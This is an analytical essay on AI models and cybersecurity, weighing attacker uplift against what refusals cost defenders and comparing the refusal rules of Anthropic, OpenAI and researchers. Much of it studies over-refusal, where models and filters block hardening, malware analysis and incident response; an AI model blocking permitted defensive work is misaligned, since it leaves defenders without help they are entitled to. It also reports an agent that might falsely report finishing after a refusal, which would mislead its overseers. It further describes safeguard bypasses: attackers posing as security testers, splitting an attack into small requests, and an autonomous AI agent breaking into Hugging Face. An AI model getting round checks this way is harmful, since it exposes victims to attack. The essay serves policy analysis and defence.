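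AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other reasons for caution. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not depend on cloud services. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching for an attack.

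The lack of defenders matters because models may be worst at hiding from them. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on individual skills in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100 per cent for simulated network attacks and for finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent for avoiding detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets. AISI's network was hardened too, so "hardened" evidently covers quite different levels of security.

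AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A novice would have almost no chance of breaking into a network like this without AI, so nearly all of the model's success rate would count as uplift. A skilled state group could probably break in without AI, so it would mainly save time, which it could use to attack more targets.

Neither attack trial shows how much defenders gain from AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were significantly better at spotting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that testing only attacks leaves out defenders' gains, and they want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to the attack.

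### What criminals have done with AI

Evidence from real crime is less systematic. Reuters interviewed three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The three said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages, play roles and write believable answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand and called ChatGPT the tool scammers used most.

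AI gives a new ability to a worker who cannot write fluently in the victim's language, but for the gang it is mostly a saving, because the gang could have found people who spoke the language. Whether AI "lets criminals do something new" therefore depends partly on whether "criminals" means the workers or the organisation.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that scammers were using Claude to make their messages more believable, and that criminals increasingly used AI at every stage of a fraud. This is a gain in quality, though Klein did not compare the messages with what the scammers could write unaided. More capable attackers also use models, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which involved Claude.

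Such cases show that criminals find AI useful, but rarely show how much it helps them. An AI company sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and it usually cannot tell what the person could do before using AI. Banks and other targets see the attacks aimed at them, but that evidence is limited too. Lawrence Zelvin, who runs the cyberfraud unit at the North American bank BMO, told Reuters that it was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails a month aimed at employees' logins. Zelvin is convinced that AI is behind some of them, but the count does not show whether a person or an AI wrote them.

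Together, the phishing experiments and the Reuters interviews are good evidence that AI saves fraudsters time. The evidence that AI lets unskilled people break into networks comes mainly from tests, the strongest of which are less than a year old. Criminals may not yet be using everything the models can do, or investigators may not yet have detected it.

### Whether refusing makes any difference

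Critics of strict safeguards often argue that refusals are pointless because a criminal can use an open-weight model that will answer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lends this some support. In mid-2026, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

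In the formula, an open-weight model raises the chance of success with the best alternative. Suppose the imaginary novice, who has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a company with the hosted model, could get a 4 per cent chance with an open-weight one. The hosted model's uplift would fall from $48,000 a week to $10,000, which is much smaller but still a reason to refuse.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. It probably matters very little for phishing, because a model from 2024 already wrote emails that seemed to work as well as an expert's. It can matter a great deal for a complete attack. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol never got through a network that its successors got through every time. Open-weight models also seem to fall further behind closed models on long attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.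 AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that closed models made in April 2026. When AISI and its US counterpart tested a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, it also trailed the leading American closed models.

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. But the delay does little for defenders whose requests those models also refuse.

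Refusals also slow attackers down. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages, but the refusals often did not stop them. Newer safeguards may be harder to get around. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay is likely to discourage a casual beginner more than a determined group, which can keep trying or set up its own open-weight model.

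Misuse of a hosted model is also easier to trace, because the company can monitor accounts, and it can then warn possible victims. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no such record, so a company that refuses everything may drive criminals to models that nobody monitors. That risk is a reason to monitor suspicious accounts as well as refusing requests. It is a poor reason to supply working attack tools, since the company might notice the misuse only after the attack.

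Cost does little to deter attackers from using open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who wants to attack many weak targets might therefore choose the cheapest adequate model even if no company refused to help.

The argument that someone else will answer also doesn't excuse a developer who is first to release a more capable open-weight model, even if others will follow. The release itself gives criminals a permanent alternative, because the developer can never withdraw the copies. The argument is convincing for phishing text and well-known techniques, which many models can already supply, but weak for help with complete attacks that only the newest closed models can provide.

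### Which material favours attackers most

A model's benefit to defenders should be measured the same way as its benefit to attackers, by how much it improves on what they could otherwise use.

On this measure, a single phishing email for training is the least worrying of the three. The security team gains little over using a vendor's library, but a criminal gains even less from one message with blanks to fill in. The balance shifts toward the criminal when a model researches named people and writes to each of them. Heiding and colleagues saved time by automating this work, but most of the saving was in research, which a training team can do without.

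Criminals, especially novices, gain the most from a complete attack tool. Defenders can also gain a lot from one. A small hospital without a red team might pay a few hundred dollars to have an agent test its network, while a professional team that already owns Cobalt Strike would mainly save time. Whether the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger depends almost entirely on who is asking.

Working malware probably helps attackers the most relative to how much it helps defenders. Attackers may gain only modestly, because they already have so much malware to copy. But defenders gain almost nothing from new working malware, because they have so many substitutes. Anthropic prohibits some uses for a similar reason, saying they offer attackers far more than defenders.

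The low ranking of phishing text is fairly certain because several experiments have measured what AI adds to it. The order of malware variants and complete attack tools is much less certain, because RAND and AISI tested whole attacks and neither measured how much a criminal gains from an AI-written variant. If such variants worked no better than the ones criminals already make by repackaging old programs, complete attack tools would rank first.

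## What refusals cost defenders

Refusing a defender's request also does harm. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where responders lost the use of leading AI models while working out what an intruder had done.

### Locked out during a break-in

The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left more than 17,000 recorded events. The responders needed to put these in order, find out which credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

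The team first sent the records to leading hosted models. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' guardrails blocked them. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Switching to an in-house model also kept all the attacker data, including the records that referred to stolen credentials, inside the company's environment. Some security teams would want that even if no hosted model ever refused them.

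Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the break-in, agrees in a post for SANS that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process. This is good advice for a company that already runs large models, but a small hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff. It would need a response firm that has such a model, or a developer that had approved the hospital for looser safeguards in advance.

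The lockout soon became a political argument. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face had written that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its caution looks wise, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced refusals.

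Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure how long the delay was, and its team still finished quickly. The incident is good evidence that a lockout can happen at a critical moment, but weaker evidence that it does serious damage.

### Refusals in a student competition

Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse defenders by analysing 2,390 prompts that students wrote during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Their study, published in March 2026, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I can't help".

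| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

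Claude refused most often (19.5 per cent) and Llama least often (6.6 per cent). The figure for hardening is the strangest, because advice on securing a system is of little use to an attacker.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often. The researchers suggest that the statement may signal that the request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often lie about having permission. A model has good reason to give an unsupported claim little weight, but not to count it against the user.

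### How far to trust the figures

The true refusal rates were probably lower. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the program had counted 50 per cent. The program treated the phrase "could be used for" as one sign of a refusal, but the phrase might easily appear in a helpful answer. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2 per cent as outright refusals, with weak answers additional to that figure, but the paper's method section combines the two.

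Some of the most striking figures come from very few prompts. Judging by the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary, and about ten of those also stated authorisation. The reported 50 per cent refusal rate for that last group therefore represents about five refusals.

Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous, which would explain some of the gap in refusals between requests with and without a statement of authorisation. But the researchers also ran a test that kept the tasks the same, and it suggests that the statement itself contributed.

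Every conversation in the study was a single question and answer, so the data cannot show how many students got help by explaining further, or how much time they lost. The paper mentions comparing teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, which would have been a better measure of harm, but it reports no result.

### What newer models refuse

The models in that study are now two years old. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer ones on 430 tasks based on known software flaws. Each task had three separate parts: finding and explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and writing an exploit that achieved an attacker's goal. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take someone towards a working attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the less dangerous proofs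 of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. None of the five would write a proof of concept, however limited. GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests of the group because it turned down only 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most, and the published rates imply that it refused nearly half of the requests for an explanation.

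The figure for Opus 5.5 probably overstates the harm to users. Nearly all of its refusals were handovers to an older model, Opus 5, and the researchers stopped each test at that point. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws, so a real user might well have got an answer from it.

The developers' filters and handovers produced 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, and the models themselves seldom declined. Campbell and colleagues' explanations for how 2024 models behaved may therefore no longer apply. This is mildly encouraging for defenders because a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

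Saebo and colleagues also repeated 50 of the tasks with a short statement of who was asking and why. The statement made little difference to three of the five models they tested this way. Opus 5.5's rate of helping with safe requests fell from 53 per cent to between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the statement, while an older model became more willing to meet risky requests. Each model tried each task only once, so chance may explain some of these changes. The results suggest that stating a purpose can make a model less likely to help with safe requests or more likely to help with risky ones.

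Two smaller findings also suggest over-refusal. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three of five runs, a very small sample. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests. They completed around 60 per cent of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. A defender who switches to such a model after a refusal gets a tool that attackers can use just as freely.

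### Unattended agents and live incidents

A person whose request is refused can do the work by hand, ask a colleague or try another model, but an agent working unattended may have none of these options. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that has to detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and then harden the system. If a refusal stops the analysis, the agent might report that it has finished and leave the system exposed.

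Refusals add up over a long task. At the competition's rates, an agent would get through both malware analysis and hardening without a refusal only about 37 per cent of the time (0.657 × 0.562), assuming that a refusal at one step does not affect the chance of a refusal at the other. This is a prediction, because the researchers did not test any agents.

A late refusal also wastes the user's time and the work already done. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, before a refusal ended its attempt. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate, so the user could try something else at once. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace before the refusal, and a dishonest user could have taken it.

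Delay matters most while an intruder is still inside. Lee points out that the attack on Hugging Face ran for about four days and that an autonomous attacker does not pause between phases. If poor analysis leaves responders unable to tell what an intruder changed, they may have to replace everything it could have touched. Even with GLM-5.2's help, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because leftover benchmark code looked just like real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

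Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained to Forlini about flagged accounts as well as refusals. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the worry is reasonable. Account-level monitoring may flag a responder who submits thousands of attack commands as an attacker. OpenAI gives a more cautious model to accounts it considers higher risk, so one false alarm could lead to more refusals later in the same incident.

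Teams can prepare for some of this by running the records of an old incident through a hosted model to see what it blocks, and by setting up agents to alert a person whenever a model refuses a step.

### Why a developer might accept false refusals

Anthropic knows that its safety margin blocks legitimate work. It uses the margin to catch more harmful requests, and also to limit the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is more likely to be something harmless that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic also presents the false refusals on Fable 5 as a tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

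A safeguard failure can also hurt defenders, as it did in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little advantage. The US government still imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

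Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how many harmless requests it blocks for each harmful one it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer receives 100,000 security requests a week:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The wider margin stops 15 more harmful answers but causes 9,000 more false refusals, or 600 for each harmful answer stopped. If a false refusal wastes ten minutes, that is 100 hours of lost work per harmful answer. The trade is worthwhile if the answer would have been working ransomware, but not if it would have been a textbook explanation. Ten minutes also understates the harm of a refusal in the middle of a break-in.

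The argument for a wide safety margin is strongest for requests to produce attack tools and weakest for requests for analysis. Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, and regards any blocks on this work as likely false positives. Allowing all analysis would still carry some risk, because a malware author could ask why a broken program doesn't work. An AI developer could allow explanations of what a program does but refuse requests to repair or improve it, though a classifier will sometimes confuse the two kinds of request.

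The margin can also shrink when a model is less dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made Opus 5's classifiers less restrictive than Fable 5's and expected them to intervene about 85 per cent less often. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into exploits. OpenAI instead varies the safeguards by user, giving vetted defenders fewer classifier refusals.

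### Requests to produce attack material

Most of this evidence concerns analysing attacks, finding flaws and hardening systems, so it is a poor guide to how often models refuse to write phishing simulations or malware samples. Even the competition's "malware analysis" category included any prompt that mentioned malware, viruses or reverse engineering, so it groups students who wanted a program explained with any who wanted one written.

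A refusal probably harms defenders less when they want imitation attack material than when they are investigating a break-in. A security awareness team can use a phishing message from a vendor's library instead, and a detection engineer can often use a disarmed malware sample. Neither is usually dealing with an intruder at the time.

A company that has just fixed a flaw may need a proof of concept to confirm that the fix works. A harmless substitute that does not trigger the flaw cannot test the fix. Five of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested would not write even proofs of concept that only crashed a program.

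## Rules for deciding what a model should provide

AI developers have to write most of their rules in advance because nobody can read every request before a model answers it. They can base a rule on the user's stated purpose, the technical content of the request, or the target and setting (whose system the user wants to affect and whether anyone depends on it).

Suppose a user wants a script that collects every password file in a company's cloud storage, and explains that the company has hired them to test its alarms. A rule based on purpose would probably allow this, because the company has agreed to the test. Under a rule based on content, the explanation wouldn't matter, only the fact that the script steals passwords. Under a rule based on the target, the decision would depend on whether the storage belongs to the client and whether the passwords in it are real or invented.

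### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign whose operators had used Anthropic's models. The operators posed as security testers and split the work into small requests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account as part of its evidence that attackers can easily convince AI agents that the work is legitimate testing.

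Splitting the work across requests causes a different problem. Each request may contribute little, even though together they supply decisive parts of an attack, as Linder, Segal and colleagues at Irregular discuss in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. A developer who judged every request on its content instead of trusting the user's explanation would therefore have addressed only one of the two tactics the GTG-1002 operators used.

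Ignoring what users say about themselves can also deny help to legitimate professionals. Jones and colleagues describe a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test a login page. Claude Code refused, partly because it could not verify that Wikipedia had authorised the test. The researchers had imagined a malicious user, so they thought the refusal was right, but a real Wikipedia engineer would presumably have got the same answer. They warn that agents trained to refuse all such work would quickly become useless to professionals.

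An admission of bad intent deserves more weight than a claim of good intent, because people seldom lie to make themselves look worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes this approach. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they want to know how much explosive to buy. OpenAI reasons that helping a person who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose.

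Linder and colleagues see a danger in relying on such signals. Three leading models refused a request to collect credentials from cloud storage and erase the audit logs when it came with an openly malicious introduction, but complied when it came without one. It was reasonable to refuse the user who admitted to bad intentions, but a mistake to help the other, because experts thought the work had little defensive value whoever asked for it.

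### Irregular's five dimensions

Irregular's framework rates the technical content of a request on five scales:

| Dimension | What experts estimate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none | All or nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Negligible | Catastrophic |
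| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would contain | A non-expert's | That of someone with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible | Protection against wide classes of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never | Routinely |

A request to examine a company's private code illustrates the contribution scale. A model that looks for typos contributes nothing to an attack. A model that looks for common security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. If the model also writes the exploits, it has done the main technical work. If it then finds other organisations with the same flaws and attacks them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack.

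Security and AI safety experts developed the scales by trial and error. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious sample requests and rated them, ignoring the user's stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. Each pair showed that a scale was missing or badly defined, and they continued until they found no more obvious examples.

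In one of the paper's examples, software starts automatically with a device. Three existing attack classifications treat this as the same technique on a Windows computer and on a certain brand of network equipment. On Irregular's scales, the Windows request is common, needs little expertise and carries low risk. The network request is less common, needs an expert and carries medium risk, partly because detection is weaker on such equipment.

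The framework has no formula for combining the ratings, but its reasoning amounts roughly to this:

offensive value = increase in the chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it does

defensive value = benefit of one answer × number of legitimate requests

The offensive value of an answer is how much it raises an attacker's chances of success. Its contribution to the task and the task's complexity together indicate this value, since a large contribution to a task that anyone could do adds little. Complex answers can also be more useful to defenders, because they may give a small security team skills it could not afford to hire.

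Linder and colleagues add up the benefit across all defenders but assess the danger one answer at a time, because they think a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. This makes sense for a complete attack tool but less for phishing, where AI helps fraudsters mainly by letting them send far more messages. The risk scale partly addresses this by accounting for how widely an attack could spread, and the researchers suggest adding a scale for how often malicious users make a request.

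A developer still has to choose which ratings justify helping with a request. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, a model would refuse to help a company make its internet domain settings more secure, because experts rated the risk of such changes as medium. The other two policies use all five scales and would allow it. The researchers don't recommend any of the three, and they say the strictest would certainly block many useful requests.

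When the ratings are written down, a developer who thinks a refusal was wrong can more easily find the rating that caused it and argue for a different one. The ratings still depend on judgement. Experts disagreed about how much experience a person would need to extract data from a particular Windows file, and their estimates of how common a request is depended on where they had worked. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that a working system would need software to assign the ratings automatically.

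The larger weakness is that the framework rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack divided into harmless-looking parts. The researchers admit this and cite GTG-1002 as an example. They call for safeguards that check a user's history and how requests fit together, though they expect even these to miss some divided attacks. Like account-level monitoring, these safeguards may also flag an incident responder whose requests look like an attacker's.

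### Looking at the target as well

The same test can be harmless on a practice server but dangerous on a hospital's network. Jones and colleagues therefore want AI agents to examine a target before deciding whether to attack it, and to weigh what they find alongside the user's stated intent. This could also prevent some mistaken refusals, such as when an agent judges by the web address alone and refuses to test a private copy of a well-known site.

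Some researchers sort targets into three categories. They say AI agents should always refuse to attack systems belonging to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, because a successful attack could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. Agents should always help with obvious practice targets, such as servers built for hacking competitions. For everything else, which covers most security work, the decision depends on context. The researchers offer this as a starting point and expect policymakers and professionals to refine it.

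Their tests suggest that models seldom make much use of the setting. They asked eight models, all now superseded, to look for flaws in test pages that blended into real websites from the four protected sectors. Six models refused at most 5 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent. A model examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. When the researchers asked what kind of site it was, most models usually recognised it as live, so they often had the information and carried on anyway.

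A permanent ban on using AI agents to test hospital networks would hurt small hospitals that can't afford a red team but could have an agent test their network cheaply, and criminals could still use open-weight models.

Companies' published rules are more flexible. Anthropic completely prohibits sabotage of power supplies, water systems and medical devices, but it might let trusted users carry out security assessments of industrial control systems. OpenAI offers separate terms to government defenders, who would be shut out by a ban on testing government systems. A reasonable compromise would be to refuse anonymous users any help with attacking live hospitals or power grids, let verified testers apply for that help, and help everyone make such systems more secure.

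Requests in the "always allow" group can also lead to harm. An agent that attacks a practice server does no harm there, but if it gives the user the tool it wrote, the user can use that tool against someone else. A safe setting is therefore a better reason to let an agent run an attack than to give the user the code.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic combines several of these ideas in its rules for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, and it lists some related subjects that fall outside them.

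| Category | Anthropic's reasoning | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Much more useful to attackers than defenders, openly criminal or extremely harmful | Developing or debugging malware; phishing that delivers malware; evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Part of professionals' daily work, but imitates real attacks | Red teaming; penetration testing; exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
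| Low-risk dual use | Tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Security awareness training; malware reverse engineering; log analysis | Allow |
| Outside these classifiers | Overlaps with cybersecurity | Fraud and scams, including social engineering without malware | Varies; other classifiers block some of it |

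What a model should provide depends mostly on the content of the request. Debugging is generally benign but is prohibited when the program is malware. Taking malware apart is benign, but improving it is not. For high-risk work, Anthropic acknowledges that the real difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it.

Calling a request "red-team work" doesn't determine how Anthropic would treat it, because such requests can fall into different categories. Red teaming often uses techniques on Anthropic's prohibited list, which includes controlling a compromised machine remotely and getting past security software. But a tester who only needs to know whether a server has a well-known flaw may be asking for something in the low-risk category.

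### OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy

OpenAI starts with a broad ban on cyber abuse and then makes exceptions. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, published on the Malay-language application page *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, defines cyber abuse to include unauthorised access, stealing credentials or data, malware, social engineering, evasion and help for known malicious actors.

The policy exempts benign defensive, educational and research work, incident response and authorised security testing. It mentions analysing malware and planning red-team exercises. To qualify, the work must not enable real-world harm, attack live systems without authorisation or give "actionable assistance for abuse".

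Both companies therefore treat malware analysis in much the same way. Red teaming looks easier under OpenAI's policy, because authorisation can make it acceptable, whereas Fable 5's classifiers should block it even when it is authorised. But OpenAI could still refuse many requests under its condition about real-world harm. Almost any working attack tool could enable harm if someone stole it, so a strict reading of that condition would leave testers with little more than planning and analysis.

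The two sets of rules differ partly because they have different purposes. Anthropic's categories describe what an automatic filter should do within moments. OpenAI's policy is part of an agreement with customers who have applied for access and promised that their information is accurate, and OpenAI can suspend those who break it. A customer's stated purpose is better evidence when lying about it has consequences, although it doesn't prove that a particular request is legitimate.

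The additional terms for government users are stricter. They ban phishing and the "deployment or improvement" of malware, without repeating the exemption for authorised tests. Someone who trains government staff could reasonably wonder whether they may use the programme to write a simulated phishing email, and would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

### The gap for phishing simulations

Neither company's general usage policy mentions phishing simulations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, has a section on breaking into computers that exempts research and testing authorised by the system's owner. Its separate section on fraud bans generating content for phishing or social engineering and has no such exemption.

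The fraud section's title refers to fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, and a harmless phishing test that an employer sends to its own staff is none of these. Anthropic probably didn't intend to ban such tests, especially as it classes awareness training as benign, but the wording could still be read that way. The section bans websites that imitate legitimate ones, and another section bans impersonating real people or organisations to mislead readers about who sent something. So a simulation that copies a famous company's sign-in page is harder to defend under these rules than one that claims to come from an invented supplier.

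OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, scams and impersonation, again without an exception for awareness tests. However, OpenAI can approve some otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners. The clearest basis in OpenAI's rules for allowing a phishing simulation is the Cyber Abuse Policy, under which an employer might argue that the simulation is authorised security testing.

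The *Model Spec* says that training a model to prevent scams is difficult because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards, so OpenAI deals with scams mainly through other safeguards. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually assume the best and help. It would usually help an awareness team that asks for one test email, but also a fraudster who asks for the same email without revealing why. This approach relies on later safeguards to stop the fraudster.

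Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also sets out general principles. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, in one of its examples Claude should assume good intent when a user asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. That question is only partly comparable to a request for a phishing email, because a warning about chemicals keeps people safe, while a finished phishing email is ready to send. ITPro also reports that Anthropic supplements the general principles with instructions on cybersecurity requests.

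An AI company could easily write an explicit rule permitting phishing simulations that an employer sends to its own staff, that collect no passwords and that lead to a training page. The model couldn't verify any of this, but honest teams would at least know they were following the rules, and the company would have a clear reason to act against anyone who used the exception as cover for real phishing.

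### Three requests under the rules

An awareness team might ask for a test email about an overdue invoice, with the link left blank. A detection engineer might ask for a working variant of existing ransomware to see whether a new rule catches it. A tester with a signed contract might ask for a tool that gains administrator rights on a client's server.

| Rules | Test email | Ransomware variant | Administrator tool |
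|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 categories | Unclear: benign as awareness training, but social engineering falls outside | Prohibited | High-risk dual use, so blocked |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy | Unclear: bans phishing, with no exemption for tests | Conflicting: one section exempts authorised testing, another does not | Allowed if the owner agrees |
| OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy | Probably allowed as authorised testing | Analysis allowed; writing it probably not | Possibly allowed, if it does not enable harm |
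| Irregular's framework | Probably allowed under most policies | Probably refused | Depends on the developer's policy |
| Jones and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Refused for a hospital, allowed on a practice server, otherwise depends |

The entries for Irregular's framework are estimates, because experts would have to rate each request. The test email would score low on complexity and perhaps moderate on defensive benefit. Even the strictest sample policy would allow the email if experts rated its risk low, but would refuse it if they rated the risk medium. Because the link is blank, the email would contribute less to a real attack.

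The ransomware variant rightly gets the least support. It could do great harm and adds little benefit, since the engineer can test the rule on disarmed samples. Its main support comes from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose section on computer systems permits authorised tool development. But the policy's fraud section bans generating content for malware without repeating that permission, and the Fable 5 classifiers should block the request in any case.

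Both companies permit analysis of the ransomware the engineer already has. For restricted and sensitive content, the *Model Spec* similarly lets a model translate, summarise or classify material that the user supplies, because the user already has it and the extra risk is small. The model may not fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant to cause harm. OpenAI doesn't extend this exception to every kind of dangerous material, but the same reasoning supports explaining malware while declining to repair it.

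A company's terms can permit work that its safeguards block, as with the administrator tool. The tester is following Anthropic's *Usage Policy* because the client has agreed to the test. The policy states that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules, and it directs such users to the company's verification programme. What OpenAI's models will do also depends on the user's access level, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reserves the company's specialised security models for the most restricted level.

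Under Jones and colleagues' rule, a model would refuse to help the tester if the client were a hospital, whatever the contract said. It could help the same tester with a practice server. Their framework doesn't firmly settle whether it should help with a retailer's live server, though many testers do this sort of job every week.

### Norms for partial help

A developer can have a model give partial help instead of a complete answer or a flat refusal, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Published rules and advice suggest several other ways to do this, each with a drawback.

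Offering an alternative is the most useful approach for these materials. The *Model Spec* encourages models to suggest other options where appropriate when they refuse. A model could give the detection engineer an improved rule, a list of behaviours to look for in logs and directions to a collection of disarmed samples. However, an alternative may not answer the engineer's question. None of these would show whether the company's security software could stop ransomware in time. If the model does not point this out, the engineer may be falsely confident, which could be worse than a refusal.

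Another option is to distinguish between advising and acting. Irregular's researchers suggest that some organisations may want a model to explain a task or write code for it, but not carry it out. This keeps a person responsible for each action and gives them a chance to notice a mistake. The distinction offers little protection once the model has written a finished program, because the user can run it in seconds. With attack tools, it may sometimes be safer to do the opposite and have an agent test a system within fixed limits, giving the user only the results.

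The clearest rule in Anthropic's policy limits work to systems the user owns or has permission to test, but a model can't tell who owns a server. OpenAI's advice to its approved security customers is more practical. It tells them to specify which systems and actions are authorised, enforce those limits through the agent's permissions, and run the work in an isolated environment. This helps keep an honest team's agent off a supplier's network, but it doesn't stop a dishonest user, who can list the victim's system as authorised.

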